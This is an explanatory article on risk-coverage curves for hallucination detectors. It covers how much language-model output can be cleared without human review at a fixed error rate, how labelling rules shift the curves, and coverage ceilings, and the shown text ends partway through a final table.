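# Risk-coverage curves for hallucination detectors: how much generated text can be cleared without human review at a fixed error rate

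## What does a risk-coverage curve show about a hallucination detector?

For a system that can withhold some of its outputs, a risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the released outputs against the share released. Machine-learning researchers first drew these curves for classifiers, such as programs that sort images into categories. They now draw them for language models, whose errors include hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the source material.

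A company that answers ten thousand customer questions a day with a language model cannot have its staff read every answer, so it needs a way to decide which ones they can skip. A hallucination detector helps by giving each output (one answer to one question, unless stated otherwise) a risk score, with a higher score meaning the output is more likely to be wrong. The operator picks a threshold, and the system clears every output that scores at or below it, which means the output goes out without a person checking it. The rest wait in a review queue.

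A low threshold lets few errors through but leaves most of the text for people to review, and a high threshold does the reverse. The curve covers every threshold, so an operator who accepts 5% errors among the cleared answers can look up how much text can be cleared without review.

### Coverage and selective risk

The definitions come from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to predict. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a classifier as a pair of functions (f, g). The predictor f turns an input x into a prediction. The selection function g returns 1 if the system should release that prediction and 0 if it should hold it back. Two averages, taken over the inputs that the system will meet, then measure its performance:

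coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Here y is the correct answer and ℓ is a loss, set to 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of all outputs that the system releases. The numerator of the second formula, called generalized risk, is the share of all outputs that are both released and wrong. Dividing it by coverage gives selective risk, the share of *released* outputs that are wrong. If g releases everything, selective risk equals the system's ordinary error rate (the base error rate). If g releases nothing, the ratio is 0/0, so the curve has no point at zero coverage.

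On a test set, counts replace the averages. If a detector clears k of N outputs and e of those are wrong, its coverage is k/N, its selective risk is e/k and its generalized risk is e/N. The two risks are easy to confuse and can differ greatly. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions and the second to 8%. The second rate is 160 times the first, but a factor of 16 comes only from answering more questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that even withholding answers at random would lower generalized risk. It would leave selective risk unchanged on average.

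*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the classifier f with a language model and defines the loss as a label that equals 1 if the answer is a hallucination. The selection function g is the detector with its threshold τ, so g(x) = 1 if the risk score r(x) is at most τ, and 0 otherwise. Many other papers use a confidence score and release answers *above* the threshold, which is the same rule with the sign reversed.

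An image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so checking it means comparing two labels, while free text needs a rule for deciding when an answer is wrong. In most of this literature, a system that withholds an answer replies "don't know", whereas in a review workflow a person reads the withheld answer. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) also suggests passing rejected cases to human experts. The formulas are the same whether the system replies "don't know" or sends the answer to a reviewer, because they count errors only among the released outputs.

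*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives "participation" as another word for coverage. In conformal prediction, a family of methods that return a set of candidate answers, "coverage" instead means the probability that the set contains the true answer.

### From reject option to risk-coverage curve

The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, some smudged or noisy, and let the machine reject a character instead of guessing. Chow's main criterion assigned preset weights to the consequences of each decision. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) states the resulting rule as rejecting an input when the probability of its most likely label falls below a threshold. Researchers in that tradition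 plot an error-reject curve, which is closely related to the risk-coverage curve because the rejection rate is one minus the coverage.

El-Yaniv and Wiener named the risk-coverage trade-off and asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can reach. They wanted a learning system that takes an error limit, "say, 2% error", and returns a classifier that stays within that limit and has the largest possible coverage. Their curve runs from a classifier that covers everything, with whatever error rate ordinary learning achieves, to one that covers as much as it can without making any errors.

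El-Yaniv and Wiener's answers hold for noise-free problems, where at least one of the rules available to the learner classifies every input correctly. If the set of available rules is finite, the learner can achieve zero error with guaranteed coverage by collecting every rule that fits the training data and rejecting any input on which those rules give different answers. If the set is infinite, coverage may no longer be guaranteed. Even for linear classifiers, some input distributions force a learner to reject everything if it must ensure zero error. El-Yaniv and Wiener take this as a warning that a very small target risk may in general leave very little coverage. Language models do not fit the noise-free assumption, so the theorems do not carry over to hallucination detectors, though the warning still seems worth keeping in mind.

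The form that hallucination research uses owes more to Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017). *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* takes an already trained network and, without changing it, puts a threshold on a confidence score. The user names a target risk, and an algorithm picks the threshold. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method could guarantee a 2% error rate with 99.9% probability while the network still answered for almost 60% of the images. An answer counted as right there if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. On CIFAR-10, a much easier set of small images, test coverage was 96% at a target risk of 5% and 79% at a target risk of 1%.

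They also used curves to compare two confidence scores on the same network. One was the network's highest output value. The other was how much the outputs varied when the network was run several times with random parts switched off. When each score was used to select 60% of the ImageNet images and only the network's best guess counted, the error rate on the selected images was 10% with the highest output value and more than 20% with the repeated runs. The network made the same mistakes in both cases, so the difference came only from the order in which the scores ranked the images.

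### Twenty answers by hand

Suppose a language model has answered 20 questions and people have labelled every answer. A detector gives each answer a risk score, and when the answers are sorted from lowest score to highest, the hallucinations are at ranks 12, 16, 18 and 20. The base error rate is 4/20, or 20%. We build the curve by raising the threshold one answer at a time and counting the hallucinations among the answers at or below it.

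| Answers cleared | Coverage | Wrong among them | Selective risk | Left for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | 5% to 55% | 0 | 0% | 19 to 9 |
| 12 | 60% | 1 | 8.3% | 8 |
| 13 | 65% | 1 | 7.7% | 7 |
| 14 | 70% | 1 | 7.1% | 6 |
| 15 | 75% | 1 | 6.7% | 5 |
| 16 | 80% | 2 | 12.5% | 4 |
| 17 | 85% | 2 | 11.8% | 3 |
| 18 | 90% | 3 | 16.7% | 2 |
| 19 | 95% | 3 | 15.8% | 1 |
| 20 | 100% | 4 | 20.0% | 0 |

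*Coverage at 5% risk* is the largest coverage at which selective risk is at most 5%. Here it is 11/20, or 55%. The operator can clear 11 answers without review, and people must read the other nine, four of which are wrong. The actual risk at this point is 0%, because even one hallucination among fewer than 20 cleared answers would put the risk above 5%.

This detector can be compared with a random one and a perfect one. A detector that scored answers at random would on average have a flat curve at 20% risk and would meet the target only by luck. A perfect detector would rank all four hallucinations last and clear 16 answers, or 80%, without an error. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this perfect ordering as their upper bound and measure how far real systems fall short of it.

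Selective risk can fall as coverage increases. Here it jumps to 8.3% when the answer at rank 12 is cleared, then falls to 6.7% after the next three answers, which are all correct. An operator with a target of 7% can therefore clear 15 answers, or 75%. An operator who stopped raising the threshold just before the risk first exceeded 7% would clear only 55%. Phillips and colleagues avoid stopping early by taking the largest threshold at which the observed hallucination rate is within the target.

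For selective risk to fall as coverage falls, a higher confidence score has to go with a higher chance of being correct. *LEMON* (2026) states this condition for a system that withholds text token by token. Even a detector that meets it on average will produce a jagged curve on a finite test set, and the jaggedness matters most when the test set is small. If the labellers had judged the answer at rank 12 to be correct, that one label would have raised coverage at 5% risk from 55% to 75%.

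### Fixing the risk or fixing the coverage

An operator with a fixed risk target can use the curve to find the largest coverage that meets it, which in the example is 55% for a target of 5%. The operator can also fix the coverage and find the lowest risk at that coverage. If staff can read only five of the 20 answers, the system has to clear the other 15, and the selective risk is 6.7%.

In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) call the fixed-risk version the bounded-improvement model and the fixed-coverage version the bounded-coverage model. They trace the bounded-improvement model to Pietraszek (2005) and write that they knew of no formal definition of the bounded-coverage model. Chow's 1957 abstract had already described the bounded-coverage model in words, as an alternative criterion that minimises the error rate for a given rejection rate.

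Franc and colleagues proved that the same strategy is optimal whether the operator fixes the error rate, fixes the workload, or uses the older version with explicit costs. The strategy is to work out the chance that the prediction for each input is wrong, then release the inputs with the lowest chance, up to some threshold. Only the position of the threshold differs. The proof assumes that these chances are known exactly, which is never true for a language model. Still, it suggests that an operator does not need separate detectors for a fixed error rate and a fixed workload.

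A 5% risk target limits the average chance of error across the cleared answers, so some individual answers can be considerably riskier. It follows from the proof that the best threshold on an individual answer's chance of error is 5% or higher. For example, if half of a system's answers have a 1% chance of being wrong and the other half have an 8% chance, clearing all of them gives a selective risk of 4.5%, which is within the target.

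The two versions need different data. To fix the coverage, Pugnana and colleagues set the threshold at a percentile of the confidence scores on held-out examples, which requires no labels. Fixing the risk does require labels, because somebody has to establish how many of the cleared outputs are wrong. With a fixed coverage, the error rate varies with the material, so someone who has promised customers a certain error rate has to fix the risk instead and let the amount of reading vary. Coverage at 5% risk comes from this fixed-risk version.

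### Whether a lower curve means a better detector

A risk-coverage curve depends on both the generator and the detector. At full coverage, the risk is the generator's base error rate, whichever detector is used. Curves for two detectors are therefore comparable only if both detectors scored the same answers.

Zhang and colleagues show how much this can matter. They looked at language models whose training teaches them to abstain, with no separate detector. Such a model has no threshold to vary, so it occupies a single point in the plot where a detector traces a whole curve. To compare the two fairly, they set the detector's threshold so that it cleared the same share of questions as the trained model, and then compared the selective risks. For a generator whose answers stay the same, their formula for the selective risk comes down to

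selective risk = b/c − ((1 − c)/c) · q

where b is the base error rate, c the coverage and q the share of the withheld answers that are wrong. At 75% coverage in the 20-answer example, three of the five withheld answers are wrong, so q is 60%, and the formula gives 0.267 − 0.2 = 0.067, the 6.7% in the table. With b and c fixed, q is the detector's entire contribution. A further term enters if the training also changes the answers.

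TruthRL is a training method that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and scores abstentions in between. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, an average of 84.3% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a detector based on semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning, and 59.5% for a detector based on the model's own word probabilities. TruthRL was therefore no better at picking out its errors than the best detector, but it still had the lower risk because it had learned to answer more questions correctly.

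Coverage alone is even less informative. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide before answering whether to solve a problem or hand it off to a stronger system. One model chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems, close to the 81.8% it could actually solve. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, because it attempted some problems it couldn't solve and handed off about as many that it could.

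### Only the ranking counts

The order of the answers and the four labels determine the whole table in the 20-answer example, so the risk scores could have run from 0.01 to 0.20 or from 300 to 9,000 without changing it. Geifman and El-Yaniv made this point when they defended the use of raw network outputs, which critics had said were poor probabilities. They argued that a score used for selection has to rank well but need not be a probability. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) likewise reduces the performance of a thresholded score to its quality as "a ranking of inputs by likely correctness".

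So the curve cannot show whether a detector is *calibrated*, meaning that 10% of the answers with a score of 0.10 are really wrong. Improving the calibration usually doesn't improve the curve either. Squaring every risk score moves the threshold for clearing eleven answers, but the same eleven answers are cleared. Rabanser and Papernot prove that this holds for any correction that preserves the order of the scores. They also tested temperature scaling, the most common correction, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities and can change the order slightly. On an image benchmark, it made the probabilities considerably more accurate but left the distance to the perfect ordering almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders the predictions, reduced that distance more than any other method they tried there.

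An operator should not read a threshold as an error rate. A threshold of 0.05 on a score meant to be the probability of a hallucination may give a selective risk of 1% or of 15%, and the operator needs labelled outputs to find out which.

Tied scores can reduce coverage at a fixed error rate. Suppose the detector in the example gave the answers at ranks 9 to 13 the same score. No threshold can separate them, so the operator clears either eight answers or thirteen. Clearing thirteen gives a risk of 7.7%, so coverage at 5% risk drops from 55% to 40%. Rounding scores into a few bins creates such ties, which is why Rabanser and Papernot advise against it for selection. Some detectors produce ties without rounding. When Phillips and colleagues ran semantic entropy on one small model's answers to trivia questions, a substantial fraction of the answers, both correct and hallucinated, scored practically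 zero.

The theory's remedy is to decide at random whether to clear each input on the threshold. El-Yaniv and Wiener's definition allows g to be a probability between 0 and 1, and the optimal strategy of Franc and colleagues uses this option only for inputs on the threshold. In the example, the operator would clear the first eight answers and then each of the five tied ones with a probability of 53%, which brings the expected coverage back up to 53% at a risk of 5%. However, an operator might find it hard to explain to a customer that their answer went unchecked because of a random choice.

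## What counts as an error, and what is the unit being cleared?

The vertical axis of a risk-coverage curve depends on who or what decides which answers are wrong. People judged the answers in the 20-answer example, but larger tests usually use a program to compare each answer with a short reference answer. If the program mislabels answers, the curve moves up or down even though the text and the detector stay the same.

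The horizontal axis, coverage, also depends on the unit being cleared. Coverage of 90% can mean 90% of answers, of claims or of tokens (the words and word fragments a language model generates one at a time).

### Labels from word overlap

The labelling rule that takes the least work to apply counts shared words. ROUGE-L, originally a measure of summary quality, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. Precision is the length of that series divided by the length of the answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. The usual score, F1, is their harmonic mean, and an answer that scores below some cut-off counts as a hallucination. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) sets the cut-off at 0.3. Other papers use 0.5, and *Revisiting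 Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists some that try values from 0.1 to 1.0.

This rule penalizes long answers when the reference is short. Suppose the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference is "1813". A correct answer of n words shares one word with the reference, so its precision is 1/n, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 2/(n + 1). With a cut-off of 0.3, every such answer longer than five words counts as a hallucination. A correct twelve-word sentence that also names Jane Austen scores 0.15. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", so it passes.

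Both examples come from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which measured how much the labelling rule matters. The study had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer questions from three public collections, and labelled the answers once with ROUGE-L at 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On a set of real Google queries, ROUGE-L labelled 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct and the judge labelled 39.0% correct. The right-hand end of the risk-coverage curve, where the system clears everything, would therefore be at 92% risk with the ROUGE-L labels and 61% with the judge's. For Llama, the shares labelled correct were 24.2% and 43.2%, but they were almost equal, at 28.1% and 29.2%, when the prompt included five sample questions with very short answers.

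The judge could label an answer "refuse", and the team counted refusals as hallucinations. On one set of 4,150 questions, Llama refused 924 times when it had seen the sample questions. Some operators would clear these refusals because they assert nothing false.

### Labels from a judge and from people

Three people also labelled 200 of Mistral's answers. The judge's agreement with them was 0.72, and ROUGE-L's was 0.14. The team had picked answers on which the two methods conflicted, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on an ordinary sample.

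A judge's labels depend heavily on its instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) separates two criteria for hallucination. Under *reference faithfulness*, an answer is a hallucination if it makes any claim that the reference doesn't support. Under *factual correctness*, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or makes a false specific claim, such as a wrong name or date. The two criteria give different labels to correct answers that add true details. The sentence that mentions Jane Austen is a hallucination under reference faithfulness, because the reference, "1813", doesn't support the claim about her, but it is not one under factual correctness. Reference faithfulness is often the right criterion for a summary, where everything should come from the source, but it makes much less sense for general questions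 with one-word references.

To measure the effect, Valjakka and colleagues had one person label 900 answers from three small models for factual correctness, using outside sources when the reference was not enough to decide. They compared these labels with automatic ones. The following table, calculated from their error counts, covers the 300 answers by Llama-3-8B, of which the annotator found 134 wrong and 166 correct. The entailment model in the second row estimates whether one text follows from another.

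| Labeller | Answers labelled wrong | Correct answers labelled wrong | Wrong answers labelled correct | Share of "correct" labels that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, tuned cut-off | 91 | 25 | 68 | 33% |
| Entailment model | 288 | 155 | 1 | 8% |
| GPT-5-mini, faithfulness prompt | 201 | 70 | 3 | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini, factual prompt | 128 | 15 | 21 | 12% |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 243 | 110 | 1 | 2% |
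| GPT-5.4, factual prompt | 141 | 20 | 13 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 145 | 27 | 16 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual prompt | 133 | 17 | 18 | 11% |

GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model than GPT-5-mini, but its labels were further from the human labels with the faithfulness prompt. It labelled 297 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers as hallucinations, while the annotator had found 153. Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar labels with either prompt. A capable judge therefore does not guarantee that the labels follow the intended criterion. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra details from the answers, the share of correct answers that failed under the faithfulness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, which suggests that the details caused many of these failures.

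ROUGE-L mostly erred in the opposite direction here. The cut-off tuned to match the human labels was about 0.07 instead of 0.3, and at that level half of the wrong answers were accepted as correct.

Human labels are the best available standard, but annotators disagree. A second annotator labelled 300 of the 900 answers, and the two annotators' labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the second annotator found about as many errors as the first, they disagreed on roughly one answer in ten. The 5% target is therefore lower than the rate at which two people disagree on this material, although a good detector may leave many of the disputed answers for human review anyway.

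### When the labels and the detector share a bias

Santilli and colleagues studied how label errors affect comparisons between detectors using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is chance. They proved that label errors independent of the risk scores add noise and may pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5, but do not favour any detector. If the errors are correlated with the scores, some detectors look better or worse than they are.

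Answer length produces this kind of correlation. One common risk score is based on the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the model's probabilities for each token. Every factor is below 1, so a longer answer tends to get a higher risk score. ROUGE-L F1 also penalises length. A long, correct answer therefore tends to get both a high risk score and a "hallucination" label, and the evaluation counts it as a successful detection.

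The Wroclaw team's results show how large the effect can be. With ROUGE-L labels on Mistral's answers to the Google queries, answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.934, higher than any of the six detectors they tested. With the judge's labels, it gave 0.634. The AUROC of perplexity, a score based on average token probability, fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and that of semantic entropy fell from 0.836 to 0.729, which made it the best of the group. (The paper gives the fall for perplexity as 45.9%, but that divides the difference by the lower value; relative to the starting value, the fall is 31%.) The team also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, which changed no facts, and the AUROC on the same questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

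Some detectors scored lower when the judge replaced ROUGE-L, but semantic entropy's score on Llama's answers to trivia questions rose from 0.769 to 0.832. Overlap labels can therefore understate or overstate a detector's performance, and no fixed discount would correct the older results.

It is less clear how well answer length predicts errors once the labels are better. Across 8 detection methods, 4 models and 4 datasets, Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last with judge labels. *The Illusion of Progress* calls length a competitive detector even with judge labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer. With sample questions in the prompt, the average length of several sampled answers reached a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, close to the 0.732 of semantic entropy. Length seems to be of some use for detecting errors, but much less than overlap labels suggest, and any new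 detector should at least beat it.

Santilli and colleagues also compared seven labelling methods with human labels on 450 answers, each checked by four people. Language-model judges agreed most closely with the annotators. The next best method was ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1, which passes an answer only if it contains all the reference's words in order. Extra words don't lower that score, but a model could exploit this by listing several answers, one of which is right.

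### From measured risk to true risk

Even random label errors change the height of the risk-coverage curve, and therefore the estimate of how much text can be cleared at 5% risk, though they may leave the ranking of detectors intact.

Suppose a test reports a selective risk of 5% on 1,000 cleared answers. The labeller marked 50 of them as wrong and 950 as correct. If 3% of the 950 are in fact wrong, that adds 28.5 errors, and the true risk is

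0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0785, or about 7.9%.

To keep the true risk at 5% with this labeller, the operator would have to bring the measured risk down to 2.1%. Labellers also make the reverse mistake, so the full formula is

true risk = m(1 − b) + (1 − m)a

where m is the measured risk, a is the share of cleared answers labelled correct that are in fact wrong, and b is the share of cleared answers labelled wrong that are in fact correct. If ten of the 50 answers labelled wrong were actually fine, b would be 20% and the true risk 6.9%.

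Taking *a* from a table like the one above would be a mistake. With the factual prompt, 12% of GPT-5-mini's "correct" labels were mistaken, but almost half of the answers in that test were wrong, and a cleared set should contain far fewer errors for the judge to miss. The judge missed 21 of the 134 wrong answers, or 16%. If it missed the same share in a cleared set with a true risk of 7%, the hidden errors would make up only about 1% of the cleared answers.

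That estimate assumes that the judge and the detector miss different errors, which may be optimistic. A plausible false answer that the model gives with high confidence could get a low risk score and also be marked correct by the judge. The errors the judge missed would then be concentrated among the cleared answers. Santilli and colleagues warn about a version of this problem in which the same language model acts as the judge and as part of the detector. The safest way to estimate a is to have people check a sample of the cleared answers that the automatic labeller passed.

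Labels that are too strict reduce coverage. A perfect detector that cleared exactly the 166 correct answers in the table would have a measured risk of 15/166, or 9%, under the labels from GPT-5-mini's factual prompt, and 42% under those from its faithfulness prompt. An operator who trusted those labels would conclude that the detector had missed the 5% target, and would send correct answers to reviewers or abandon the detector.

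### Wrong text and wrong verdicts

Some papers use "risk" and "coverage" for a different curve, where the detector may abstain when it can't tell whether a text is a hallucination. Coverage then means the share of texts on which the detector gives a verdict, and risk means the share of those verdicts that are wrong. A correct verdict of "hallucination" counts as a success on this curve, but the text still can't be cleared. For example, if 96% of outputs were hallucinations, a detector that flagged every output would have a risk of 4% at 100% coverage but would clear no text.

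*HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) describes a detector that checks whether a text follows from its source. It combines the outputs of two entailment models with simple measures such as word overlap, and a small classifier turns these into a probability of hallucination. When the detector classified every summary in a public test set, 71.2% of the summaries it flagged were hallucinated. When the least certain cases were left unclassified, reducing coverage to 89.4%, the figure rose to 79.8%. This is useful for someone who wants to avoid false alarms, but it doesn't mean that 89.4% of the summaries can go out unread.

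The precision, recall and accuracy that Goswami and Kurra report for the detector without abstention imply that half of the summaries were hallucinated and that the detector flagged about 60% of all summaries. An operator who cleared the other 40% would release text with a selective risk of 18.5%. The same calculation gives 45% cleared at 25% risk for dialogue, and about half cleared at 2.6% risk for short question answering. Goswami and Kurra chose their thresholds to balance precision and recall on the flagged texts, so a different threshold might suit clearing better. Finding how much text an operator can clear at a fixed error rate requires a curve that measures errors among the cleared texts.

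### Answers, claims and tokens

Li and colleagues clear questions instead of answers. They sample 20 answers to each question and count the question as safe if at least 18 pass the ROUGE-L test. Up to 10% of the sampled answers to a "safe" question can therefore fail, so even a detector with zero measured risk could release wrong answers. Conversely, a question with 17 good answers out of 20 counts as an error, although a user who asked it would probably get a good answer.

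For long answers, the choice between whole answers and single claims matters even more. Suppose every answer contains 20 claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The share of answers without any error is

0.98²⁰ = 0.668, or about 67%.

This text has errors in 2% of its claims, so an operator with a 5% target per claim could clear all of it without a detector. But 33% of the answers contain at least one error, and the error rate per claim would have to fall to about 0.26% to bring that down to 5%.

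Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a model that misunderstands a question may get many claims wrong at once. If the errors were concentrated in as few answers as possible, 98% of answers would be error-free, and if each error fell in a different answer, only 60% would be. The independent case is fairly close to the lower figure. An operator who knows only the error rate per claim can't tell where in this range the share of error-free answers falls.

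When errors are counted by answer, one wrong claim in a 20-claim answer sends the 19 correct claims to a reviewer too. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, avoid some of this by filtering claims while still setting the target for the whole answer. Their method splits an answer into claims, scores its confidence in each and deletes those with low scores. It sets the cut-off from labelled examples, aiming for everything left in a new answer to be correct with a probability the user picks. An operator can then clear the shortened answer, but it may lack a true and important detail. The share of claims kept is also a kind of coverage, but it differs from the share of answers released in full.

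Valjakka and colleagues point out that splitting an answer into claims makes the assessment finer, but that someone still has to decide whether a true claim missing from the reference counts as an error.

*LEMON* measures coverage and error in tokens. It monitors a language model's internal attention patterns as the model writes and can stop the answer when a hallucination becomes likely, so the user receives only the text before that point. *Token coverage* is the average share of each answer that the user receives. Selective risk is the share of the delivered text that is hallucinated, with each answer weighted by the fraction delivered. A 200-token answer delivered in full with one wrong date three tokens long has an error rate of 1.5% on this measure, but it would count as one whole error if the unit were the answer.

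In one test, on Llama-2-13B's answers to questions about supplied passages, the monitor reduced the hallucination rate of the delivered text by more than 43% at 90% token coverage. Only 73% of the answers were delivered in full. The other 27% accounted for all of the missing text, so they lost 37% of their length on average. An operator with a review queue would need to send those answers to a reviewer, who could not simply approve the missing text because the model never wrote it.

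## What determines how much output can be cleared at 5% risk?

The share of text that an operator can clear at 5% risk depends on how often the generator is wrong and how well the detector separates wrong answers from correct ones. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) make the same division in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, where a system can prevent a "silent failure", or undetected error, either by not making the error or by detecting it. A short derivation, which counts whole answers and assumes that every label is right, shows how the two factors combine.

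### Three rates and one inequality

Let p be the base error rate, s the share of correct answers that the detector clears at some threshold, and b the share of hallucinations that it clears at the same threshold. (In two earlier formulas b had other meanings.) Correct answers make up 1 − p of the output and hallucinations make up p, so

coverage = (1 − p)s + pb

selective risk = pb / [(1 − p)s + pb]

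The operator wants the selective risk to be at most r. Multiplying both sides by the coverage and collecting the terms with b gives pb(1 − r) ≤ r(1 − p)s, and therefore

b/s ≤ [r/(1 − r)] × [(1 − p)/p]

With a base error rate of 20%, there is one wrong answer for every four correct ones. A 5% target allows one wrong answer for every 19 correct ones among the cleared answers. To meet it, the detector has to clear correct answers at 19/4, or 4.75, times the rate at which it clears hallucinations. The required ratio is 2.1 with a base error rate of 10% and 12.7 with 40%.

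The 20-answer example can serve as a check. When the operator clears 15 answers, they include 14 of the 16 correct answers and one of the four hallucinations, so s is 0.875 and b is 0.25. The ratio b/s is 0.286, which exceeds the limit of 0.211 for a base error rate of 20%. The threshold therefore misses the 5% target, which agrees with the 6.7% risk in the table.

The same arithmetic applies to a negative medical test. Here p is the prevalence of the disease, s is the test's specificity, and 1 − b is its sensitivity. Selective risk is the chance that a person who tests negative has the disease, which is one minus the negative predictive value. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki (2024), in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, point out that predictive values depend on prevalence, so a negative result from a test with fixed sensitivity and specificity can be much more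 reassuring in one population than in another.

If p is at most r, the right-hand side of the inequality is at least 1. Clearing everything makes s and b both equal to 1, which satisfies the inequality, so the operator needs no detector. For example, *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors on compact models, reports a hallucination rate of 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions. An operator with a 5% target could release all of those answers without review. ARC-Challenge is the only set in the benchmark where this operator would not need a detector, and it is also where the detectors had their highest average AUROC, 0.660.

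### The limit for a perfect detector

At a threshold where the selective risk is exactly r, the correct answers make up 1 − r of everything cleared. Since they also make up (1 − p)s of all output,

coverage = s × (1 − p)/(1 − r)

A perfect detector clears every correct answer before any hallucination, so s is 1 and coverage reaches its maximum of (1 − p)/(1 − r). With a 5% target, this maximum is 94.7% at a base error rate of 10%, 84.2% at 20% and 63.2% at 40%. It is slightly higher than the share of correct answers because the operator can also clear hallucinations until they make up 5% of the cleared answers. Any other detector's coverage is s times this maximum.

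The perfect ordering that Rabanser and Papernot use as an upper bound gives the same result. If a is the generator's accuracy, accuracy among the cleared answers is 100% up to a coverage of a, and a/c at any higher coverage c. Setting a/c equal to 1 − r gives the formula. On a small test set, even a perfect detector can fall short of the ceiling because answers come in whole numbers. In the 20-answer example, it stopped at 80% coverage because a 17th answer would have raised the risk to 5.9%.

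*Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) includes a simulation of a detector that reaches the bound. Correct predictions got random scores between 0 and 0.5, wrong ones got random scores between 0.5 and 1, and the resulting curve matched the bound exactly at several accuracy levels. But the simulation used the correct labels to assign the scores. Rabanser and Papernot note that the bound assumes no inherent noise. If a question is ambiguous and the reference answer reflects only one reading of it, the question and answer may not contain enough information for any detector to tell that the labeller will mark the answer wrong.

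The ceiling can be low. Ministral 8B, a small model from 2024 that Phillips and colleagues tested, answered 71.5% of general trivia questions correctly, 50.3% of biomedical questions and 23.3% of questions adapted from medical exams. A perfect detector could clear 75%, 53% and 25% of those answers, respectively, at 5% risk. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to elicit common misconceptions, the compact models in *HalluScan* had a hallucination rate of 93%, which puts the ceiling at 7%. Stronger generators would have higher ceilings on all of these questions.

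The labelling rule also affects the ceiling, because it determines the measured value of p. For Mistral-7B's answers to the Google queries, the ceiling is 8% with the ROUGE-L labels and 41% with the judge's labels.

An operator can estimate p before choosing a detector by having people label a random sample of the output. If 40 of 200 sampled answers are wrong, the base error rate is probably between 14% and 26%, which puts the ceiling between 78% and 90%. If most of the sampled answers are wrong, a better detector will not make the plan workable.

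### A detector with an AUROC of 0.85

To find s for an imperfect detector, we need to know how its scores are distributed. In a simple model, the risk scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and those of hallucinations follow another with the same spread but a higher average. *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* describes this as perhaps the most common model of the ROC curve (the AUROC is the area under it). Its only parameter is d, the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

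The gap between the score of a random hallucination and that of a random correct answer has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2. AUROC is the chance that this gap is positive, so

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.85 requires d/√2 = 1.036, which gives d = 1.466.

Now take a base error rate of 20% and a target of 5%. If scores are measured from the average correct answer, a threshold t clears the shares

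s = Φ(t) and b = Φ(t − 1.466)

and the inequality requires b/s to be at most 0.2105. Raising the threshold always raises this ratio in the two-normal model, so trial and error soon finds the highest permitted threshold:

- At t = 0, s is 0.500 and b is 0.071. The ratio is 0.143 and the selective risk is 3.4%, so there is room to clear more.
- At t = 1, s is 0.841 and b is 0.321. The ratio is 0.381 and the risk is 8.7%, which is too high.
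- At t = 0.363, s is 0.642 and b is 0.135. The ratio is 0.2105 and the risk is 5.0%.

The coverage is then 0.8 × 0.642 + 0.2 × 0.135 = 0.540. Out of 1,000 answers, the system clears 513 of the 800 correct ones and 27 of the 200 wrong ones, 540 in all, and sends the other 460 to reviewers. An answer exactly at the threshold has a 13% chance of being wrong.

The same steps for the other two base error rates give the rest of this table.

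| Base error rate | Correct answers cleared (s) | Hallucinations cleared (b) | Coverage at 5% risk | Ceiling for a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.0% | 42.6% | 85.2% | 94.7% |
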